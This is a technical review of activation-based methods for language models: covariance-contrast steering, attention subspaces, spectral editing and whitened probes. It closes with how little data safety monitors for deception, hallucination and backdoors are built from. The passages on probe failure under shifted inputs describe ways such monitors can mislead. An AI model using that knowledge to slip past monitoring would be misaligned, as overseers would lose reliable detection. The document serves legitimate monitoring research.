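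Because ΔC relates two different spaces, its singular value decomposition is more suitable than its eigenvectors. The decomposition gives one set of directions for queries and a matching set for keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues define the rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. With singular values of 10 and 1, the first accounts for 100/101 of that sum, or just over 99%, so this cut-off would exclude a real second dimension one tenth as strong.

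They first trained single attention heads on the artificial task of finding the one item out of 16 that matched a query on both features. The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two features together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. They then swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both features moved all the attention from the original item to the other one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

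### Ranks inside Llama

Some attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. For each of five categories, ΔC had rank 1 and so gave a single direction. Swapping keys in the space spanned by these five directions moved far more attention to items of another category than a random five-dimensional swap did. Some attention stayed on the original items, so the heads must also use features that the method didn't capture.

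They also studied how the model tracks which object is in which box. A prompt might list nine pairs, starting with the hat in box O and the jam in box Z, and end with a question about where the jam is. The model could find the box by the jam's identity or by its position as the second object in the list. The subspace for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the one for identity usually had rank 9 or 10. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

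Order has a rank of only two or three, which means that the nine positions share a compact arrangement. If each position had a separate direction, order would need about eight dimensions after centring. The rank of 9 or 10 for nine objects does not appear to be an artefact of the number of objects, because the ranks levelled off as the researchers added more. A probe with a single direction would read only a small part of an object's identity.

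Whether a mean difference could have found these features depends on the prompts. For any set of queries with matching and non-matching keys,

E[q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ] = q̄(k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ + Cov(q, k⁺ − k⁻),

where bars denote averages. The first part always has rank 1, and its direction for keys is their mean difference. In the category experiment, every query behind the matrix for fruits asks for fruits, so the queries are probably similar and the first part probably dominates. The rank of 1 is then what one would expect, and the average key of a fruit minus that of everything else would have given nearly the same direction.

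A mean difference, however, cancels order completely, because the queried object appears equally often in every position and the matching and non-matching keys therefore have the same average position. Only the second part of the formula contains order. Plain PCA on the queries and keys shows order in its first few components, but it doesn't show how many of them represent order or where the object's identity is represented.

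The matrix for order may still contain a contribution from the means. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues built it from uncentred vectors and used the same queried object in every prompt, so the matching box was always that object's box. One of the two or three dimensions could therefore reflect the object instead of its position. Subtracting the average query before multiplying would remove that contribution. The swaps are somewhat reassuring because they worked on prompts that asked about other objects.

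Researchers can also use the recovered subspaces to break down a head's attention scores. They split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, which gives three numbers that add up to the original score. In one example, a sizeable share of the score remained unexplained. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the overlap counts toward whichever part they remove first.

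The method has a more serious limitation when a head has too few dimensions for its features. In the artificial task, a 16-dimensional head might have to match two features with 12 dimensions each. It then stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and the recovered ranks become unreliable. Swapping one feature would also disturb the other. Ranks of 3 and 10 leave plenty of room in a 128-dimensional head, but real heads presumably store other features too, and it is not known how often they use superposition. The researcher must also choose which feature to look for in advance, and the model may not treat it as one unit. In the artificial task, heads with enough dimensions split each feature into its independent coordinates.

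### The same subtraction used for steering

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, use a difference of cross-covariances to make a model pay more attention to passages that the user has marked. For 100 synthetic contexts, they record each head's keys three times: with the context alone (H), with a relevant question (H⁺) and with an irrelevant one (H⁻). They then decompose

Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻)/N,

where N is the number of contexts, and strengthen the marked tokens' keys along the leading directions. Any direction that relates to both conditions in the same way drops out of the subtraction. A mean difference between H⁺ and H⁻ would provide one direction per head, and it would cancel any shift whose sign depends on the context.

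PRISM-Δ, or a variant that also edits the value vectors that attention passes on, matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 cases across five models and four benchmarks. The subtraction contributes only a little to these results. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to name a person's occupation from a marked biography, accuracy was 79.8% without steering.

| | Equal weight for every head | More weight for heads that respond more |
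|---|---|---|
| Without the subtraction | 91.44% | 91.52% |
| With the subtraction | 91.42% | 92.38% |

The subtraction made no difference when all heads had equal weight, and added 0.86 points when the heads that responded most to the question's relevance had more weight. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy by 0.28 points with equal weights and raised it by 0.72 points with unequal weights.

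## Steering vectors cleaned by contrasting covariances

A mean difference contains everything that differs on average between two sets of texts. If the examples of a concept also share a topic or writing style, steering with their mean difference pushes the model toward that topic or style too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use a covariance contrast to remove such confounds from the vector, a method they call Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). It is unrelated to contrast-consistent search, which has the same abbreviation.

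### From mean shift to cleaned vector

The method needs examples of several classes, such as a list of concepts plus some neutral text. It builds a steering vector for one class, the target class t, in the following steps.

1. At one layer, average each text's activations over its tokens.
2. Compute the mean μ_c of each class, then the average of these means, μ_G. The target's mean shift is δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
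3. Compute each class's scatter S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples.
4. Subtract the average scatter S̄ of the other classes, multiplied by a weight r: A_t = S_t − rS̄.
5. Keep the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix W.
6. Project the mean shift onto them. The steering vector is v_t = WWᵀδ_t.

While the model writes, the researchers add v_t to each token's activation, scaled to a chosen fraction of that activation's length.

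Steps 4 and 5 are contrastive PCA with several background classes. Unlike CSP, which maximizes a ratio, they maximize a difference, so they don't need to invert an estimated matrix.

The method centres every class on μ_G instead of on the class's own mean, so the scatter contains both the covariance and the displacement of the mean:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.

A direction can therefore rank highly because the target varies a lot along it or because the target's mean is far from zero along it. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) pooled positive and negative sentences and took the top ten directions of the uncentred second-moment matrix. In two Gemma models, these directions captured at least 95% of the squared length of the mean difference for sentiment, compared with about 10% for the top ten directions from the positive or negative sentences alone.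 Pooling equal numbers of each adds the term ¼ΔμΔμᵀ, where Δμ is the mean difference, which is absent from the matrix for either set alone.

Mixing the two kinds of information makes the choice of k important. Suppose class A of the four-coordinate example is the target, and there are so many other classes like B that μ_G nearly equals B's mean. At r = 1, coordinate 4 again ranks first and the mean difference second. With k = 1, the method keeps only coordinate 4, along which the mean shift is zero, so it produces no steering vector. With k = 2, it returns the plain mean difference. A difference in variance can't produce a steering vector by itself, because step 6 needs a mean shift to project. The mean shift also determines the sign of the vector, which CSP leaves undetermined.

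### What the weight r does

Suppose all classes have the same covariance Σ, and there are so many of them that the other classes' displacements add almost nothing to S̄. Then A_t = δδᵀ − (r − 1)Σ. If m is the largest eigenvalue and w its eigenvector,

δ(δᵀw) = [(r − 1)Σ + mI]w.

Since δᵀw is a scalar, w points along [(r − 1)Σ + mI]⁻¹δ. For k = 1, this is a point on Sadeghi and Becker's path from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference, with λ = m/(r − 1). The vector is the mean difference at r = 1 and the Fisher discriminant at r = 1 + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where m is zero.

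In the earlier two-dimensional truth example, raising r from 1 to only 1.1 turns the vector from the mean difference to the direction at λ = τ, and r = 3.04 gives the Fisher discriminant. A larger r can therefore turn the vector away from the concept, which usually weakened steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. Xenos and colleagues chose k = 1 for about a quarter of their AxBench vectors. The correspondence is only approximate because real classes differ in covariance.

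### Planting a topic

To test the method on a known confound, Xenos and colleagues used ten concepts from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a steering benchmark built from short descriptions such as "words related to fishing". A language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction and is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

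The researchers sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They then compared the mean shift δ_t with the cleaned vector and with an "oracle" made by using the topic labels to remove the topic direction from δ_t.

| Trained on the skewed set | Score | Cosine with the topic direction |
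|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Cleaned vector | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | 0.583 | 0 |

With balanced topics, the mean shift had scored 0.565, so the skew lowered its score by 46%. The cleaned vector lost only 12% of its own balanced score. The mean shift had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction, compared with 0.5% for the cleaned vector. The oracle's recovery confirms that this one direction caused most of the drop.

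A small example shows why the method can find the topic without labels. Let coordinate 1 record the concept and coordinate 2 the topic. The target's mean shift is (2, 3), where the 3 comes from the skew, and its variance is 1 along each coordinate. The other classes cover many topics, so their scatter is 1 along coordinate 1 and 16 along coordinate 2. Then

A_t = [5 − r, 6; 6, 10 − 16r].

With k = 1, the vector's cosine with the topic is 0.83 at r = 0, 0.42 at r = 1 and 0.15 at r = 3. Maximizing the ratio of the two scatters, as CSP does, gives a cosine of 0.08 and doesn't require choosing r.

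The cleaning works here only because the topic varies among the other classes. If their scatter along coordinate 2 were 1 instead of 16, A_t would be δδᵀ + (1 − r)I. Its top eigenvector is the mean shift for every r, so all of the topic would remain. In practice, if only the target's examples had a certain format, the direction would include the format as if it were part of the concept. The planted topic was a favourable case, since varied instructions are likely to spread the other concepts over several topics.

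Researchers can also estimate the unwanted directions separately. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes running each mathematics question through the model without its solution, then projecting the resulting directions out of a vector for steering reasoning. The paper calls this a heuristic because the unwanted content in the vector may not lie exactly in those directions.

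### Three models and four benchmarks

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They covered 50 AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, seven emotions and TruthfulQA. For traits and emotions, a language model rated how strongly the text expressed the target, and steering strengths counted only if they kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. For TruthfulQA, the score was the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100.

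The table gives the results for Gemma. Linear-AcT is a method that shifts and rescales each coordinate to match the target's distribution.

| | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Target's own principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
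| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Cleaned vector, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Cleaned vector, k and r tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned vector beat every other steering method in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its narrowest win was 83.1 to 82.9, on personality in Llama. On AxBench it led the next-best steering method by 0.28 to 0.32, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better in all three models.

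The comparison somewhat favours the tuned vector. For each concept, the researchers chose k and r by a vote over three folds of the evaluation prompts, then took the steering strength with the highest score. AxBench supplies only ten prompts per concept, and the mean difference had only its strength to tune. The version with k = 32 and r = 1 gives a fairer comparison. It beat all the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, and both losses were on personality.

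The TruthfulQA result depends on covariance more than the others do. With only two classes, truthful and untruthful, their displacements from μ_G are equal and opposite, so

A_t = Σ_t − rΣ_u + (1 − r)δδᵀ,

where Σ_u is the covariance of the untruthful class. At r = 1, which tuning selected in five of six cases, the displacement disappears. The method then projects the ordinary mean difference onto directions chosen entirely by the difference in covariance. In Llama, the version with k = 32 and r = 1 scored 79.9, against 51.8 without steering.

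Some of this gain may come from answering more questions rather than answering more truthfully. In one example, Qwen declined to comment on who collects baby teeth from under pillows, which counts as truthful but uninformative. With the cleaned vector, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth. Sadeghi and Becker found no direction that clearly beat the mean difference for truthfulness, but the two results are compatible because Xenos and colleagues graded written answers and didn't hold side effects equal.

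### Centring and projection

Contrastive Covariance Steering changes the mean difference by measuring the shift from μ_G instead of from one neutral class and by projecting the result. Xenos and colleagues tested these changes separately on AxBench. Projection raised the score of the plain mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 and the score of the mean shift from μ_G by 0.17 to 0.19. Both changes together raised the score of the plain mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47, so centring on μ_G without projection must have raised it by about 0.17 to 0.30. Either change alone provides roughly half of the full improvement or more, so they probably remove some of the same confounds.

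AxBench has an obvious confound for both to remove. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the texts that contain a concept, while the model to be steered wrote the neutral texts. The texts for a concept also come from one genre (prose, code or mathematics), while the neutral texts come from all three. The mean difference between the two sets therefore includes differences in which model wrote them and in genre, as well as the concept.

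Centring shrinks what the concepts have in common relative to what is specific to each. Suppose every concept's mean contains the same authorship vector s plus its own part u_c, and the neutral mean contains neither. The plain mean difference for the target concept t is then s + u_t. With N comparison concepts and the neutral class, the target's shift from μ_G contains s/(N + 2) and u_t(N + 1)/(N + 2), so authorship shrinks to 1/(N + 1) of its former size relative to u_t. This is a sixth with five comparison concepts and an eleventh with ten.

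The measured effect of N fits this pattern. Adding 5 to 10 comparison concepts improved the score markedly compared with using the neutral class alone. The score then levelled off, at 0.811 with 10 concepts and 0.814 with 20, and declined at 50. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a large pool introduces noise or concepts related to the target.

### Human ratings and long conversations

A language model graded most of these results, so Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 responses on ten AxBench concepts, without telling them which method produced each one. People ranked the five conditions in the same order as the automatic judge. The cleaned vector averaged 1.01 from both people and the judge. Linear-AcT, the runner-up, averaged 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other. In pairwise comparisons, the cleaned vector won on 58–67% of the instructions.

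The study is better evidence for the ranking than for individual scores. Most responses had only one rater. When several people rated the same response, they agreed exactly on the concept rating 55% of the time. The researchers also left out code, mathematics and punctuation, so the ten concepts don't represent the whole benchmark. Responses steered with the cleaned vector were less relevant than unsteered ones on 41% of the instructions and less fluent on 33%.

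The methods were also compared in 20-turn conversations with Qwen, covering five concepts and 30 conversations per method. With the cleaned vector, the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept fell from 93% at the start to 80% by the end. These replies kept the concept but lost some fluency. With the mean-difference vector, the share fell from 36% to 10%, mostly because the model began to repeat itself. With a system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%. Every reply stayed fluent, but fewer replies contained the concept as the conversations went on.

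### Spectral editing as a forerunner

In 2024, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, had already used second moments to edit activations. For each prompt, they recorded a neutral activation h, an activation h⁺ after a good answer and an activation h⁻ after a bad one. They computed two cross-covariance matrices,

Ω⁺ = average of h(h⁺)ᵀ and Ω⁻ = average of h(h⁻)ᵀ,

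and took the singular value decomposition of each. One projection keeps the directions in which h varies most with h⁺. The other drops those in which it varies most with h⁻. During use, they apply both projections to the original activation, add the results and rescale them.

If Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ were identical, one projection would keep the directions that the other dropped, and the sum would equal the original activation. The edit therefore changes the activation only if the matrices differ. Since both matrices involve the same prompts, they probably have much in common, so the edit should be small.

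The results were modest. Projections computed from a different dataset, HaluEval, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 36.96% to 39.41%. Swapping the roles of good and bad answers lowered it to 35.13%, which is evidence that the directions relate to truthfulness. The 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. On a test of social bias, the linear edit raised the smaller model's accuracy from 43.0% to 43.8%. A nonlinear edit raised it to 56.2% but lowered accuracy on a general question-answering test from 22.8% to 14.9%.

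Xenos and colleagues included spectral editing in their comparison, where it barely changed the output. In Gemma it scored 0.24 on AxBench and 24.8 on emotion, close to the unsteered scores of 0.17 and 23.2. The tasks put spectral editing at a disadvantage because it filters what is already in an activation. Filtering can help a model choose between two answers it has represented, but AxBench tasks require content such as fishing vocabulary in a reply about something else, and adding a vector helps with that.

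### Tuning, sample size and use as a monitor

The r selected by tuning varied widely. For names and entities, it was 10 in Llama, 0 in Qwen and 300 in Gemma. Tuning selected r = 0, which removes the contrast, for 8 of the 150 AxBench vectors and 5 of the 21 emotion vectors. Some of this variation is probably noise because there were so few prompts per concept, as it was when brain-computer interface researchers tuned their penalties on small calibration sets. Tuning k and r still raised AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19 over the shared setting.

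The cleaned vector's lead also depends on how much quality a user is willing to lose. With no quality requirement on AxBench, the vector improved on unsteered text by 404%, compared with 198% for Linear-AcT. When fluency and relevance both had to reach 1.6 out of 2, only 11 concepts remained, and the vector's improvement was 91%, compared with 87% for the target's own principal components.

Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that scatter estimates become unreliable with few examples. AxBench provides 72 examples per concept, while Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. In pure noise, the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix estimated from so little data would be about 73 times the true variance. Subtracting the other classes' scatter wouldn't remove the corresponding direction, because its variance would be large by chance only in the target's examples. Real activations have most of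 their variance in fewer dimensions, which makes the problem less severe, but some of the k directions may still be due to chance. Spectral editing began to help with only 25 examples per class, although it improved with more.

Nobody has tested Contrastive Covariance Steering as a monitor, and Xenos and colleagues say that this would require a separate evaluation. Success at steering is a poor guide to how well a method would work as a monitor. In Wu and colleagues' original AxBench experiments, the mean difference and a logistic probe detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940, but the mean difference scored 0.239 at steering and the probe scored 0.098.

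A simpler cleaning method had mixed effects. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the leading principal components of neutral text from eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. The cleaned directions worked better for recognizing emotions. A positive-minus-negative direction built from them also steered sentiment more strongly than any of 50 random directions, while the uncleaned version did not. But cleaning did not consistently improve a probe that used the eight directions to read sentiment, possibly because it also removed some of the sentiment information.

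The method could still help with detection if the data change after training. Suppose that, in the two-coordinate topic example, the concept is no longer linked to topic, and topics vary as widely in both classes as they did in the comparison classes. The original mean shift would then have an AUROC of 0.59, and the vector cleaned with r = 3 would have 0.89.

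## Whitened probes and misleading correlations

A feature such as topic can correlate with the labels in the training data but not in later data. A probe that relies on that feature will then fail, even if its test results were perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports two truth probes that were both perfect on held-out examples where the model complied with its instructions. On another set of trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

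When many directions fit the training data, the one a logistic probe learns depends partly on how much the activations vary along each. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this often favours misleading features, and that whitening the activations before training removes the bias. But whitening reduced AUROC in the hallucination experiments, so it does not help in every case.

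### Why a logistic probe favours high-variance directions

As *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out, when there are more dimensions than examples, one can usually find weights that give every training example a score exactly equal to its label, +1 or −1, which makes the data separable.

Let yᵢ be the label of example i, +1 or −1, and let hᵢ be its activation after subtracting the overall mean. For a probe with weights w, the example's margin is yᵢwᵀhᵢ, which is positive if the probe classifies it correctly. The logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or about e^(−margin) when the margin is large. If w separates the data, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights would grow without limit if there were no penalty ε‖w‖². As ε shrinks, the weights grow and the examples with the smallest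 margin dominate the loss.

For example, suppose w has length 100. A direction whose smallest margin is 1 per unit of length has a loss of about e^(−100) on its worst example. If the smallest margin is 0.9, that loss is e^(−90), about 22,000 times larger, and no improvement on the other examples can make up for it. The best direction therefore approaches the one whose smallest margin is largest, called the maximum-margin classifier. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) proved this for a vanishing penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent with no penalty slowly approaches the same direction. Its distance from that direction typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

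The maximum-margin classifier is also the shortest w for which every margin is at least 1. To see what "shortest" favours, let λₖ be the variance of the training activations along the k-th eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and wₖ the probe's weight along it. Define vₖ = √λₖ·wₖ, the change in score when the activation moves by one standard deviation. Then

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Changing the score by 1 per standard deviation requires a squared weight of 1 along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.04 along a direction with variance 25. An ordinary L2 penalty also contains the sum of squared weights, so the bias toward high-variance directions also exists when the classes overlap.

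Whitening sets every λₖ to 1, which turns the cost into Σ vₖ². Whitening uses only the covariance of the activations, so the researcher doesn't need to label the misleading feature or even guess what it is. It doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalized probe trained on overlapping classes with more examples than dimensions, because that probe can undo any invertible transformation.

With a strong penalty, the whitened probe approaches the Fisher discriminant. A formula in Holstege and colleagues' proof shows that even a weakly penalized one points along Σ⁺Δμ, the Fisher end of Sadeghi and Becker's path, when there are more dimensions than examples and the classes are the same size. Here Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the sample covariance matrix, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero.

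### A true feature, a larger misleading one and a lot of noise

Holstege and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 artificial examples. The true feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The misleading feature matches the label 90% of the time, has the same amount of noise, and is then multiplied by 5. Another q coordinates contain only noise and together have an average squared length of 400. In the test data, the misleading feature matches the label only 50% of the time.

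Without the noise coordinates, the maximum-margin probe would use the misleading feature very little, since any weight on it lowers the margins of the 100 or so examples where it disagrees with the label. The noise coordinates let the probe memorize those exceptions. Compare two ways of giving every training example a margin of about 1:

- Using only the true feature takes a weight of 1, which costs 1² = 1.
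- Using half of each takes weights of 0.5 and 0.1, which cost 0.25 + 0.01. The exceptions then score 0 and each needs another 1 from its noise. This costs about 1/400 per exception, or 0.25 in total.

The mixture lowers the training objective to 0.51, about half its value for the true feature alone. But the memorized noise doesn't help on new data, where the probe is no better than chance when the two features disagree.

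In whitened coordinates, the penalty is the variance of the score over the training examples. Both solutions give scores of about ±1, so the mixture loses its advantage. Its noise weights also randomly perturb the other 900 scores, which adds a variance of 100/q, or 0.2 with 500 noise coordinates, so the true feature now has the lower penalty.

In the simulations, the whitened probe was nearly perfectly accurate when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, even on the group where the features disagree. When there were more noise coordinates than examples, it still did much better than the ordinary probe. Holstege and colleagues prove for this second case that, as the data grow, the true feature contributes 0.97 to the whitened probe's score and the misleading feature contributes 0.02.

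The limit makes whitening look somewhat better than it is. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise coordinates, the formula from the proof gives about 0.64 and 0.28. When there are more dimensions than examples, the whitened probe is the shortest weight vector that scores every training example at exactly ±1, so some of the preference for high variance remains.

Whitening also can't help if the misleading feature predicts the training labels too well, because whitening removes only the advantage that the feature gets from its size. If the noise in both features had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the limits would be 0.40 and 0.24. Even with unlimited data, the probe would classify only 64% of examples correctly where the features disagree, compared with 84% for the true feature alone.

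### Two image benchmarks and one text benchmark

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard datasets with known misleading correlations. They divided each dataset into groups by label and misleading feature, and measured accuracy on the group where the probe did worst.

| | Waterbirds (images) | CelebA (images) | MultiNLI (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Water or land bird | Blond hair or not | Whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another |
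| Misleading feature | Background | Gender | Negation word |
| Training examples | 4,795 | 162,770 | 206,175 |
| Smallest group | 56 | 1,387 | 1,521 |
| Worst-group accuracy after whitening | Up 13.5 points | Significantly higher | No significant change |

The image probes used the final layer of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the text probe used BERT. The researchers chose the penalty by measuring accuracy, with each label weighted equally, on validation data that had the same misleading correlation. The method therefore used no group labels.

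Researchers often use standardization instead, which takes less compute. It divides each coordinate by its standard deviation but leaves the correlations between coordinates. On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardization by 23.6 points, so standardization was about 10 points worse than doing nothing. Results were similar with newer networks, except that standardization matched whitening on CelebA.

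The text result is the most relevant to language models, but it is the weakest. To check whether whitening had changed the probes as intended, Holstege and colleagues measured wᵀΣw/wᵀw, the variance of the score per unit of squared weight, which fell on all three datasets. The MultiNLI probe therefore moved to lower-variance directions, but these were no more reliable. Negation words may not produce an especially large variance, and they can be useful evidence about whether one sentence implies another.

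Whitening also improved two existing methods on Waterbirds. One of them, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains the probe on equal numbers of examples from each group, which requires labels for the misleading feature. Most other combinations of method and dataset showed no significant change in worst-group accuracy, and one, on MultiNLI, lost 0.8 points.

### When examples and dimensions are nearly equal

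Whitening divides by the square root of each sample eigenvalue, and the smallest eigenvalues can be far too small by chance, as they were in CSP's denominator. The table shows the effect when the true variance is 1 in every direction. In this calculation, the researcher knows the mean difference exactly, inverts the sample covariance matrix without shrinkage, and could reach an AUROC of 0.95 with the true matrix.

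| Examples per dimension | Smallest nonzero sample eigenvalue | AUROC of the Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

With 1.1 examples per dimension, whitening stretches the direction with the smallest eigenvalue about 21 times, even though that direction contains only ordinary noise. The distortion is worst when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, and it shrinks as the two numbers move apart. With fewer examples than dimensions, the pseudoinverse discards the directions with zero sample variance, and the smallest remaining eigenvalue is larger than it is when the two numbers are close.

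The same thing happens in the artificial example. With 1,010 noise coordinates for 1,000 examples, the noise in the whitened probe's score on new data has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the signal. Simulations confirmed that whitening without shrinkage performs poorly when the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples.

Holstege and colleagues' remedy is nonlinear shrinkage, a method by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the sample eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately, instead of moving them all toward a common value by the same fraction. In the simulations, whitening with nonlinear shrinkage kept a large advantage over the ordinary probe even when there were at least as many noise coordinates as examples. On the real datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not significantly, and hardly changed on MultiNLI.

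That is unsurprising given the sizes of these datasets. ResNet-50's final layer has 2,048 coordinates and BERT's has 768, so there were about 2.3 training examples per dimension for Waterbirds, 79 for CelebA and 268 for MultiNLI. Probes on large language models often have fewer examples per dimension.

### When whitening should help and when it should hurt

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested whitening on ordinary classification tasks, without deliberately making correlations differ between the training and test data. Average accuracy fell for all eight models. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over five kinds of whitening.

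| Task | Examples | BERT, 768 dimensions | LLaMA, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 3,777 | 86.2 → 82.2 | 90.4 → 60.8 |
| Question types | 5,956 | 86.7 → 83.7 | 90.3 → 60.8 |
| Subjective or objective | 10,002 | 95.2 → 93.3 | 96.6 → 86.7 |
| Film reviews | 10,664 | 81.0 → 78.8 | 87.1 → 75.9 |

LLaMA lost about 30 points on the two tasks where the number of examples was closest to the number of dimensions, and about 10 points on the larger tasks. BERT, with far more examples per dimension, lost 2 to 4 points. On a smaller dataset of 1,513 sentence pairs, LLaMA lost only 5 points, but it had started at 72%, not far above the score from always choosing the larger class.

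Besides the problem of noisy eigenvalues, whitening can erase information about which examples are alike. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that models whose first layer connects to every input, including linear probes, can learn from the inputs only through the dot products between examples. When there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes all the training examples equally long and orthogonal to each other, so their dot products no longer show which ones are alike. With many more examples than dimensions, the theory predicts little harm, but in one experiment on small images, networks trained on whitened data were still 20% less accurate with about ten times as many examples as dimensions.

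A preference for high-variance directions is useful when they contain signal and the low-variance directions contain mostly noise. In a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the weight along the k-th eigenvector covers a fraction 1 − e^(−λₖt) of the distance to its final value by time t, so the model learns high-variance directions faster. Stopping early then keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening makes the model learn both at the same speed.

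Whitening should therefore help a penalized probe when the misleading feature has a larger variance than the true one, the correlation breaks after training, and there are enough examples to estimate the small eigenvalues. It should hurt when the high-variance directions contain the signal or when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Shrinkage or discarding the lowest-variance directions reduces the problem of having too few examples. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses whitened Llama-2-7B activations to choose training data and reports the best results with 768 of the 4,096 dimensions.

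The first condition is hard to check without knowing the misleading feature, and it may not hold for deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that a principal component's variance did not predict whether it would be useful on new kinds of deception.

The hallucination experiments met the conditions under which whitening does harm. Lee and colleagues had 0.8 to 0.9 training examples per dimension for TruthfulQA, 1.1 to 1.3 for FaithDial and about 4 for HaluEval. If the whitened probe behaved like an unshrunk Fisher discriminant and the unwhitened probe's AUROC was the best possible, the calculation behind the table of sample eigenvalues predicts an average AUROC of 0.80 for the whitened probe over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The measured average was 0.790. The match is partly luck, since the calculation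 ignores errors in the mean difference and, when there are fewer examples than dimensions, assumes the clouds are round.

It predicts about 0.71 for TruthfulQA, 0.75 for FaithDial and 0.94 for HaluEval, so nearly all of the loss should have come from the two smaller datasets. The Fisher discriminant reached 0.920 with shrinkage, which also suggests that the main problem was the estimated covariance matrix, not the correction itself. The tests could not have shown the benefit of whitening, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples and any misleading correlation still held.

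## Safety monitors when the inputs change

A deployed monitor processes conversations unlike the ones its developers collected, and the model it monitors may also change. Brain-computer interfaces face the same gap between calibration and use, where their main problems are scarce samples, drift and artefacts. All three also occur in monitors for deception, factual errors, policy violations and backdoors, though not always in the same form.

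### How little data monitors start from

A covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. A matrix for 64 electrodes has 2,080, and one for 4,096 activation dimensions has 8,390,656, about 4,000 times as many. If an EEG trial contains 16 independent samples, a session with 75 trials per class has 1,200 samples per class, or about 19 per electrode. A researcher would need about 77,000 independent activations per class to have the same number of samples per dimension with 4,096 activation dimensions.

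Monitors are usually built from far less data. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for states such as happiness and boredom from 20 to 24 questions, each answered under two opposite instructions. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used 29 to 200 pairs of texts per domain to detect violations of written rules. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained a probe for medical errors on 800 texts in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) gave their backdoor detectors 4,409 clean examples in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

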